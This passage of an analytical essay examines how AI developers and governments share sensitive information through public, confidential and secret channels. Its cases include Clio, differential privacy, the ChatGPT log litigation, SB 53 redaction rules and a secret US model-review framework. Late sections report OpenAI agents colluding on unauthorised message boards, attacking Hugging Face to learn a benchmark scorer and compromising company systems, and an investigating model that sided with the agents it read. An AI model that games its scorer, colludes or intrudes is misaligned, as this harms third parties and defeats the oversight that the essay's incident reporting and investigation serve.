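3. Clio discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again leaving out private details.
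5. A model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
6. A model sorts the groups into broader categories, which analysts can browse.

In one example from WildChat, a user asked how to make a father character for the game Minecraft. Clio put the request in a group whose title described help with video game development. From that title, an analyst would learn something about what people use chatbots for but nothing about this user.

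To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing, though real conversations may be messier. They also ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final descriptions. They defined private information broadly, to include anything that could identify a small group, such as a business with 15 employees.

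The privacy result is less conclusive than 5,000 conversations might suggest, because each description covers a group of conversations. If the groups averaged 100 conversations, as the paper assumes when it estimates costs, there were about 50 descriptions. Finding no leak in 50 descriptions is compatible with a true leak rate of nearly 6%. Outside researchers have since argued, in *CLIOPATRA* (2026), that an attacker can extract private information from summaries like Clio's.

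Outsiders who read Anthropic's published results have to trust that the company ran Clio on a fair sample and reported what it found. They can test the method on public conversations, but they can't check Anthropic's claims about its own users this way.

Clio's public results also can't show that serious misuse is absent. The minimum group size, which protects people with unusual requests, also hides rare requests for help with something like a biological weapon. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio will miss a single case of extreme misuse. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it switches off the minimum sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic used this method to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines. The company can therefore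 examine some kinds of misuse in more detail than it could show the public.

### Adding noise to a count

Clio's privacy depends on models following instructions, and Anthropic can only test how often they do. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. Tamkin and colleagues thought it was hard to apply to Clio's written descriptions, but it works well for numbers.

Take two sets of records, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them includes a particular person. Let M be the procedure that turns records into a published result, and S any set of possible results. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

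Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including someone's records can make any result at most 10.5% more likely. Anyone who sees the result therefore learns very little about whether that person's records were used.

To publish a count this way, a developer adds a random number to it. One person can change a count of users by at most 1, so it is enough to draw the number from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε. This distribution is a bell-like curve with a sharp peak at zero. When ε is 0.1, the scale is 10, and the random number falls between −30 and 30 about 95% of the time.

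Suppose a million people use a chatbot in one month, 10,000 of them ask for help with their taxes, and 3 ask for help making a nerve agent. The table shows where the published count would fall 95% of the time.

| True number of users | Published count if ε = 0.1 | Published count if ε = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 9,970 to 10,030 | 9,997 to 10,003 |
| 3 | −27 to 33 | 0 to 6 |
| 0 | −30 to 30 | −3 to 3 |

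The noise changes the count of tax questions by 0.3% at most in these ranges. But if ε is 0.1 and the developer publishes a count of 12 for nerve agents, the true number could easily be 3 or 0. If an observer thought there was a 10% chance that three users had asked about nerve agents and a 90% chance that none had, no published count could raise the 10% estimate above 13%. It would be just as hard for a developer with no such users to prove that it had none.

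With ε at 1, the noise is smaller and the same observer's estimate could rise from 10% to 69%. But each person in the data would be less protected, because their records could make a result 2.7 times as likely. Publishing the count a hundred times at an ε of 0.1, with fresh noise each time, would let readers average out most of the noise. But the values of ε add up, so the privacy guarantee would be only that of a single release at 10.

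Differential privacy protects each person by making the result nearly the same whether or not their records are included. If three people's records are the only evidence of serious misuse, the result has to be nearly the same whether or not the misuse happened, and a better method of adding noise would not change this. To support a claim about rare cases, a developer has to let someone examine those cases directly, as investigators do when they read transcripts after an incident.

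### The ChatGPT logs

In the news organisations' lawsuit against OpenAI, the two sides couldn't agree on who should examine the evidence. The New York Times sued in December 2023. The news organisations wanted ChatGPT's logs so that experts could study how it drew on their articles and how often it attributed false statements to them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*.

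In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete. This worried users who expected their deleted conversations to disappear. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would fight any demand that compromised its users' privacy.

The news organisations asked OpenAI for 120 million of its tens of billions of logs, then accepted its offer of 20 million (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). OpenAI would first de-identify the logs by removing names and other details that point to a particular person. In October 2025 it changed its mind and proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work.

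A search would have exposed far fewer people. If one conversation in a million reproduced an article, the sample of 20 million would contain about 20 such conversations, and the rest would belong to people with no connection to the case. But the news organisations would have had to trust their opponent to find all 20. Judge Wang also decided that conversations without copied text were relevant. OpenAI argues that its copying was fair use. That defence depends partly on whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the original articles, which ordinary conversations could help to show.

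Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample in November. OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, arguing in its memorandum that disclosure on this scale was disproportionate to the needs of the case (OpenAI, 2025). Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. According to Lee, he thought that the reduced sample, the de-identification and a court order restricting use of the evidence protected users well enough, and that users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that Judge Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". This is a lenient test, so he did not have to decide whether he would have made the same rulings himself.

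De-identification that removes too little can leave a user recognisable without a name, for example if they mention a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job. In this case the complaint was that it had removed too much. OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly a thousand per conversation, and Judge Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. News Plaintiffs say this version still hid many of their names and web addresses, which they needed to find their articles.

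In March Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The news plaintiffs say that OpenAI had already de-identified 78 million conversations for its own research while telling the court how hard it would be to prepare 20 million. In July they asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs, partly because it had deleted or replaced about a tenth of the logs they had selected. OpenAI replied in August that they were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). By 2 November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which would decide issues without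 a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "simply a pretext" in a letter of November 2025, and they have some support. OpenAI itself had proposed the 20 million logs, and Judge Wang wrote that de-identifying all of them and then refusing to hand them over did not "bode well" for the company. If OpenAI already had a large de-identified collection, concern for users does not easily explain its objection to preparing a smaller one. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action claiming that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. That claim is unproven, but if it is true, OpenAI was less protective of conversations when sharing them served its own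 purposes.

Still, the users' interest in privacy was real even if OpenAI's motives were mixed. Judge Wang called the privacy considerations "sincere". Nobody asked the people in the sample for permission, and only OpenAI, which also stood to gain by withholding the evidence, argued for their privacy. A neutral expert could have searched the full sample and given both sides the results, which would have exposed fewer conversations without requiring the news organisations to trust OpenAI. The expert would also have had to study the unrelated conversations, since the court had found them relevant.

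### Governments that promise to respect rights

Governments also make promises about personal data. One case study in the CSET brief concerns "democratic AI", AI that a government designs and uses with commitments to human rights, civil liberties, data protection and privacy. The brief says American support for democratic AI sends a powerful message about the country's values, but could cause a rift with partners that don't share them and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy.

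The charge is especially hard to answer when it concerns secret surveillance. The best evidence that a government keeps its promise would be records of whom it watched and why. Publishing them would expose those people, many of whom may have done nothing wrong, and reveal the government's methods. Like companies, the government can cite people's privacy when it is mainly worried about protecting its methods or avoiding embarrassment.

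Secrecy also weakens the promise itself, because nobody can punish a violation they don't know about. Suppose secret surveillance is worth 20 to a government, and the trust it would lose if exposed is worth 50. It has an incentive to break its promise if the chance of exposure is below 40%. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is only 5, so even a government that doesn't intend to respect privacy has little to lose by making the promise.

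Foreign observers who can't see how a government behaves will judge it by the cases that leak. Those cases probably overrepresent abuses, since people have little reason to leak files showing that officials followed the rules. But a government can be accused of hypocrisy for violating privacy only if it has promised to respect privacy. That promise gives critics a standard to hold the government to, and it is more credible if the government also gives someone outside the surveillance agencies the power to check whether it is kept.

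## Public, confidential and secret channels

AI developers can choose who receives information about their models, much as a government can let an independent body check its surveillance records without making them public. If a company describes a model's hacking ability on its website, anyone can later hold it to its words, but attackers can read them too. Telling an official privately protects the details, but the company can later deny what it said. A channel is confidential if outsiders know that it exists but not what passes through it, and secret if they don't know it exists.

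A confidential statement can be more believable than a public one if the recipient can check it. Suppose a developer would gain 15 by falsely claiming that its model is safe. If it makes the claim in public, with a 40% chance of being exposed and losing 50, its expected loss is 20, which exceeds the gain. If it makes the claim privately to an official who can't check it, the chance of exposure might be 10% and the loss 30, so the expected loss is only 3. But a regulator with the power to demand test records might catch the lie 80% of the time. With the same loss of 30, the expected loss is then 24, more than for the public lie. However, the public benefits only if it trusts the regulator.

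### Speaking to two audiences at once

Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons's *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) shows that a sender may be honest when addressing two audiences together, even if it would mislead either one alone.

Suppose a developer's model is either strong or weak, and only the developer knows which. If investors think the model is strong, they provide funding that is worth 10 to the developer if it is strong, but only 5 if it is weak, because the developer can then make less use of the money. If a regulator thinks the model is strong, it requires tests that cost the developer 6 in either case. Whatever the truth, the developer would call the model strong when speaking privately to investors and weak when speaking privately to the regulator. If it has to make one statement to both audiences, calling the model strong gains it 4 if the model is strong and loses it 1 if the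 model is weak, so it tells the truth.

A second audience can also make an honest sender less open. A developer might tell a regulator about a near-accident in private, since both want to prevent the next one, but hide it if customers would also find out. Public channels are therefore more useful for claims that a developer would exaggerate to one audience and play down to another, and confidential channels are more useful for problems that the developer and the regulator both want to fix.

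### Why a secret signal can be credible

The political scientists Austin Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in *Covert Communication* (2017) that governments can send credible signals through covert action, such as secretly arming one side in a foreign war. The intended audience often detects such an operation even when the public doesn't, and can judge its scale. Their argument contrasts with Fearon's idea of tying hands, which seems to leave little room for secret signals because the public can't punish a leader for breaking a promise it never heard.

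A government that acts covertly also spends money and weapons, risks retaliation from its rival, and risks trouble at home if the operation becomes public. A government that cared little about the outcome would be less willing to accept these losses and risks. Secrecy may even make a message more effective, because a rival can back down without its own public seeing.

An AI system that finds software flaws could produce a signal of this kind. For example, a government could privately show a rival a working attack on the rival's electricity grid. The demonstration would be convincing, but the rival will repair the flaw and the government will lose the use of that attack. The rival may also wonder how many other flaws the government has found, and may treat the demonstration as the start of an attack.

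Carson and Yarhi-Milo wrote mainly about showing resolve. Their argument applies less well to secret restraint, because a rival is more likely to notice weapons arriving in a war than a model a company has decided not to release.

### The disclosure dilemma

Governments also need to choose an audience when they catch someone else breaking the rules. Suppose an engineer in a rival's data centre gives a government records showing that the rival is training a forbidden model. If the government publishes the records, the rival may work out who supplied them, but if it publishes only the accusation, other countries can't check it.

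Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this the disclosure dilemma in a 2019 article of that name. They argue that an international organisation can ease it by receiving the evidence in confidence, examining it and acting on it without revealing its origin. Using data on intelligence given to the International Atomic Energy Agency, they found that after the agency improved its protection of secrets, governments shared more and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The drop in suspected facilities is harder to attribute to secrecy alone, because the agency was also strengthening its inspections after its failure in Iraq.

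Their solution gives considerable influence to governments with good intelligence, which can report their enemies' violations and keep quiet about their friends'. The organisation therefore has to investigate for itself and give the accused a chance to answer, without revealing enough of the evidence to identify the source.

An employee who reports an AI company also risks being identified, because if only six people knew of a document, the company can more easily work out who passed it on. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. This gives those employees a confidential alternative to going to the press or staying silent.

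### Redaction in California and the EU

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They may redact material on the grounds in the table below, which include complying with other laws. If they do, they must describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as they can without defeating its purpose, and keep the redacted material for five years.

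Martinez (2025), writing for the *American University Business Law Review*, notes that the right to redact applies only to published documents. This matters because California also has a confidential channel. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal model use, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Martinez also notes that developers often license material from other companies under confidentiality agreements, which may conflict with their legal duty to disclose.

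*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a full confidential report on each model that poses systemic risks. They then publish a summary where the public needs one to assess or reduce those risks.

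| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the public receives | The framework and model reports, with redactions | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed |
| Grounds for leaving material out | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Keeping safety and security measures effective, sensitive commercial information |
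| Duty to explain omissions to readers | Yes, as far as the reason for redaction allows | None in the rule on publication |
| Who receives the full report | Nobody automatically | The AI Office, except where national security law requires redactions |
| How long the developer keeps the records | Five years for redacted material | At least ten years after the model's release |

An ordinary reader can't force a developer to reveal the missing text under either system. In California, only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general could argue that a heavily redacted report doesn't comply, and a court could examine the original, which the developer would still have. But someone has to suspect a problem first, and the published explanation may be the only clue, though an employee who has read the full version could supply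 a better one.

In the EU, the AI Office can compare the full report with the summary without waiting for a complaint. The Commission's powers to request information, demand access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Members of the public can request documents the Commission holds and go to court if it refuses, but EU law on access to documents protects commercial interests and public security.

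The European design is therefore better for catching dishonest redactions, because an official sees both versions, but worse for readers who don't trust the official. Storing many companies' full reports in one office also gives spies an attractive target. California could keep requiring developers to explain their redactions and let the attorney general inspect a random sample of the originals. Developers would then risk being caught even if nobody had complained, and the state would hold far fewer secrets than under the European design.

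### The undisclosed American framework

The US government has chosen a much narrower audience for its own rules. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the order gave agencies 60 days to prepare a classified process for deciding which AI models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", and a voluntary framework, which it did not classify, for early access to them. Under the framework, developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to such models and work with it to select "trusted partners" who would also get early access.

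Officials completed the AI framework by the start of August and discussed it with industry on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three sources who said the government did not plan to publish it and would give the details only to participating companies. The AI Now Institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those companies.

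Leaks have given outsiders some idea of the contents. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported that the White House's AI vetting plan would exempt lower-cost "open" models. Fortune (2026) described high-security environments for models under review, with detailed logs of who used the models and limits on access by the developer's own staff. Those limits would matter because companies often use a model internally before releasing it. But nobody outside the process can check whether the leaks are accurate or complete.

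It is also unclear how voluntary the framework is. The order rules out mandatory licensing (Fortune, 2026). But according to Protect Democracy's complaint, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive on 12 June that led the company to suspend worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. After this episode, developers may hesitate to refuse a voluntary review.

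Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results, or even say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and found the process "productive". Customers learn little from his statement because they don't know what the reviewers looked for or whether they asked for changes. The secrecy also hurts careful developers, because the public can't tell whether a model passed a demanding review or an easy one.

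The government closed a public channel at about the same time. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main government body testing AI models, to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the order, though it continued to test models internally. In November the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, was still not publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure could weaken the centre's findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it more money and attention. Its budget is $10 million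 a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

#### The request for the records

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives people a right to request federal records. It requested the text, the participants, the terms and the legal authority, but not the classified tests. It sued on 1 September.

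The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly everything of interest redacted. He could tell that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were part of the discussion, but little else.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, a further 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the group. Bot Mutiny, a little-known site, gives the most detailed description in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which summarises the letter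 and the government's index of the records.

| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity information-sharing law, privileged government communications |
| Draft executive order, dated 24 May, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, confidential commercial information |

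The index shows that the government was naming trusted partners on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so it began choosing who got early access before it had finished the rules. Protect Democracy had also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws, but the index lists no terms of participation for it.

#### How good are the reasons for secrecy?

The White House has argued that some of the tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. That is a good reason to withhold the tests, and perhaps the scores that trigger a review, since a developer who knew those scores could aim just below them. It is a weaker reason to withhold the procedure, which the order treats separately.

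The government has a stronger case for withholding the list of trusted partners. According to Bot Mutiny, officials say they derived it from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. A list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model would also help a spy steal that access. But the government could publish its criteria for choosing partners without naming any of them.

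On 3 August a White House official accepted that the framework was unclassified, but reportedly said this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In October, however, the government withheld the framework under FOIA's national security exemption, which covers only properly classified information. The official may have been mistaken, or the government may have classified the document later. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a record after someone has requested it, but only document by document and under the direction of a senior official. A court could therefore ask who classified the framework and when.

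The claim of privilege is also easier to accept for the draft order than for the framework. Privilege protects advice and drafts so that officials can speak frankly, but it doesn't usually protect rules an agency has adopted, and the government has already explained the framework's rules to the companies it reviews. The government's claim that it can't release even part of a record is hard to accept for the framework, since the published order already reveals the 30-day limit.

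Protect Democracy argues that the government should publish its rules because Congress can't oversee rules it hasn't seen, and excluded companies can't know why others got access. Its lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that such secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling", according to Fortune. TNW describes a letter in which organisations on the left and right that disagree about AI policy also call for publication.

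All this shows that outsiders would struggle to find out if officials had favoured a company, though it isn't evidence that they have. There is a safety argument too. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company and outside researchers published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Protect Democracy points out that researchers now working on that problem can't know whether the government's review tests for it. Foreign governments can't tell either, so the US gets little credit abroad for whatever care the framework requires.

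#### Who could open it

A judge may decide whether the government has to release the records. In another FOIA case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained that courts consider a refusal afresh and that the agency has to justify it. Judges can read the withheld records in private, though they often defer to the government on national security. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on these records by 6 November.

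Congress could obtain the framework sooner. According to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), Democrats take control of both chambers and gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027. A committee could read the framework without publishing it, which would let elected critics judge the government's reasons while protecting any real secrets.

A bill introduced on 10 November would replace the voluntary review with a mandatory one. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the Commerce Department would write the regulations and the National Security Agency would review the models, normally within 30 days. Federal agencies publish their regulations, so companies and the public would know the rules even if the results stayed secret.

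The administration has been more open about a separate accord it signed with six companies in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The public will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor but may not learn what the auditor finds.

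### Telling a rival about an accident

A government may need a confidential channel most urgently when an AI system causes trouble in another country. The US set up a direct hotline with Moscow after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and CSET says the US benefited from it. In September 2026 the US announced a channel with China for AI incidents, along with a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

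A government can use a direct channel to tell another government that an incident was an accident. The message is cheap talk, but it can still inform the other side because both governments want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. A government that attacked deliberately also has reason to call it an accident, and timing can help the other side tell the two cases apart.

Suppose American AI agents break into a Chinese network, and China would otherwise think an accident and an attack equally likely. Suppose also that the US would report 80% of accidents before China noticed them, but only 20% of deliberate attacks, because a warning would help China stop them. After an early report, China should put the chance of an attack at 20%. If China finds the intrusion first, it should put the chance at 80%, and a late claim that it was an accident shouldn't change that estimate, since the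 US would say that either way.

An honest sender can report late because it doesn't know what its own systems have done. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that month's attack, and OpenAI took another four days to work out that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If American developers noticed only half as many accidents in time, the US would report 40% of them early, and China's estimate after finding an unreported intrusion would be 57% instead of 80%. Silence would alarm China less, but an early report would also reassure it less, leaving its estimate at 33%. Better monitoring inside AI companies therefore makes the channel between governments more useful.

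Using the channel can also expose secrets. To explain how an AI agent got in, the US might have to describe a flaw that its own spies use. China might have to reveal how it watches its networks to prove that it has found the intruder. An early report can leave out most of this, but it needs to identify the affected system and describe how to stop the agent. The two sides can argue about the cause later.

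### Telling investors

A company that sells shares to the public must describe its business and risks in documents that investors, regulators and competitors can all read. As in the example of two audiences, every reader gets the same statement. A developer seeking a high share price will want to show that its models are strong, but it must also disclose important dangers.

False statements in these documents can be expensive because investors can sue over them directly, whereas readers of an SB 53 report depend on the attorney general to bring a case. Under section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over an untrue or misleading statement in the document used to register new shares, if the fact matters to investors. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, though for most later statements they have to show intent or recklessness.

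Investors have already used this kind of liability against Alphabet, Google's parent company, for not disclosing a security problem. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed the data of Google+ users, and Alphabet then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let part of the investors' case go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle it. An AI developer might face a similar claim if it warns that its agents "could" escape control when they already have.

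Other listed companies, such as Meta, already file these documents. The channel was still a prospect for the leading independent developers in September 2026, when Protect Democracy's complaint described two of them as reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public.

Even after such a sale, filings would cover only part of what the public wants to know. The law protects investors from losses caused by false statements, so a danger that falls mainly on people who aren't investors may not count as important enough to disclose. Lawyers also tend to list every conceivable risk, because a warning makes a company harder to sue, so readers can't tell which risks worry its engineers. A specific statement, such as the number of times agents left their test environment that year, would be much more informative, since investors could sue if the company knew the number was wrong.

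## Outside investigators and what they may publish

Investors can sue over a false number in a company's filing only if somebody discovers that it is false, and the company usually holds the records that would show this. An outside investigator can read those records in confidence and publish only a conclusion. The public then has to trust the investigator instead of the company, which is an improvement if the investigator saw the right records, understood them and was free to report what they showed.

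AI companies have tried several versions of this arrangement, which differ mainly in who controls the published text. In one version, the company writes the public account. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys AI companies about safety, that outside groups had tested its o3 model and that it reported their findings in its own system cards where possible and relevant.

METR, a non-profit that studies what AI models can do and how they might escape control, had more say over its May 2026 report on risks from AI agents. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and review non-public evidence. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve non-public evidence for the public version. METR chose its own wording, but a company could withhold any non-public evidence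 it disliked.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym began exchanging messages. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the benchmark's scorer worked.

AI executives pressed OpenAI for details, but its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the company was still investigating (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). On 29 July OpenAI agreed to admit three outsiders from two safety non-profits: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They published their findings, and the terms they had worked under, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

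The investigators had planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts, which record what each agent did and how it reasoned. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of intrusion. They were suitable for reconstructing the break-in, but could have left out agents that joined the conversation and did nothing suspicious. After the investigators noted in a draft that their data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators already had some of these, and reviewed about 1,300 in all.

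They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board itself, which they used to test OpenAI's selection. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity in the period. OpenAI had supplied both collections, but to hide an agent it would have had to remove that agent from both consistently.

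The second and third visits suggest that an investigator's list of gaps can put some pressure on a company to fill them. If OpenAI had refused to provide the extra data, readers of the published report would have learned that the data was incomplete and wondered why.

The investigators also could not question the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could request data from OpenAI's systems but could not retrieve it themselves. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. Most of the transcripts seemed to be missing a little of the agents' activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had been reset. OpenAI told the investigators that it had not redacted the transcripts, and they noticed nothing to contradict this.

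#### What was out of scope

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The company said in a conference talk that its agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May and had continued to compromise the company's systems after 13 July. The investigators could not examine either activity.

The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators said it had, because an estimated 30–40% of the benchmark's target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and an agent with an impossible task has a reason to look for a way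 to cheat.

This finding is useful, but a faulty benchmark is a more comfortable explanation for OpenAI than faulty training, and the investigation did not cover training. It also did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had argued in a post shortly before the agreement that investigations should establish the motives behind such misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. The agreed scope included the motives but not how they arose.

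#### Too much to read

Three people working ten hours a day for six days would have had about eight minutes for each transcript. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and a person would need around fifty hours to read a million. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators checked parts of it.

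About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they worried that its summaries might be too charitable. Wijk later called it "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators did not notice it lying to them, but were not confident they would have caught it.

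More time on site would have helped with this by letting the investigators check more of the analysis by hand. But nobody could have read all of it, and an investigator of a similar incident next year may have to rely on AI even more. It therefore matters who supplies the model, because a company that provides both the records and the model that reads them could influence the result through either, even if it doesn't do so.

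### What the company could cut

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could outline the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Citing intellectual property, it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty excerpts, although the private report had contained over a hundred. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some quantities and some details of how it had trained and used the research model.

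Raw reasoning can be commercially sensitive because rivals may use it to learn how a company trains its models or to train their own. That is a good reason not to publish 1,300 transcripts, but a rival would probably learn little more from a hundred short excerpts than from thirty.

A "redaction summary statement" on the report's first page says that, apart from the cuts noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The people who signed it had read both the redacted and unredacted versions and did not work for OpenAI, so it is better than an explanation written by the company, which is all that California's redaction rules provide.

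A worked example shows how much the statement could help readers. Suppose half of all investigations find something seriously damaging, and companies always cut it. Every published report then looks clean, and a reader should assume a 50% chance that any one of them has had something damaging cut. Now suppose investigators can attach a statement that nothing important is missing, and they refuse to sign in 80% of the cases where something is. Out of 100 investigations, 50 reports carry an accurate statement and 10 carry a false one, so a reader who sees the statement should put the chance of a damaging cut at 10 in 60, or about 17%.

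If investigators who hope to be invited back refuse only 40% of the time, there are 30 false statements, and the chance that a given statement is false is 30 in 80, or 38%. The same statement would then be much weaker evidence, and a reader couldn't tell this from the report.

METR and Redwood accepted weaker terms for another project that summer. Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from each group reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could redact sensitive information. This time the researchers could not independently disclose the redactions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They expected greater transparency in future evaluations. Like the first reader in the example, someone who reads the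 summary has no statement to go by.

### Credits, invitations and independence

METR took no payment from OpenAI, as its policy requires, but accepted about $400,000 in free credits for running OpenAI's models. METR couldn't spend the credits on salaries, so they were a weaker inducement than a fee. But the investigators still depended on OpenAI for the speed of their work, because the company limited how many tokens they could use per minute. It raised this limit from 40 million to 400 million by the third visit.

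Future access is a more serious problem. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR relies on good working relationships with AI companies. They knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident, and this affected judgement calls they made while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their substantive conclusions.

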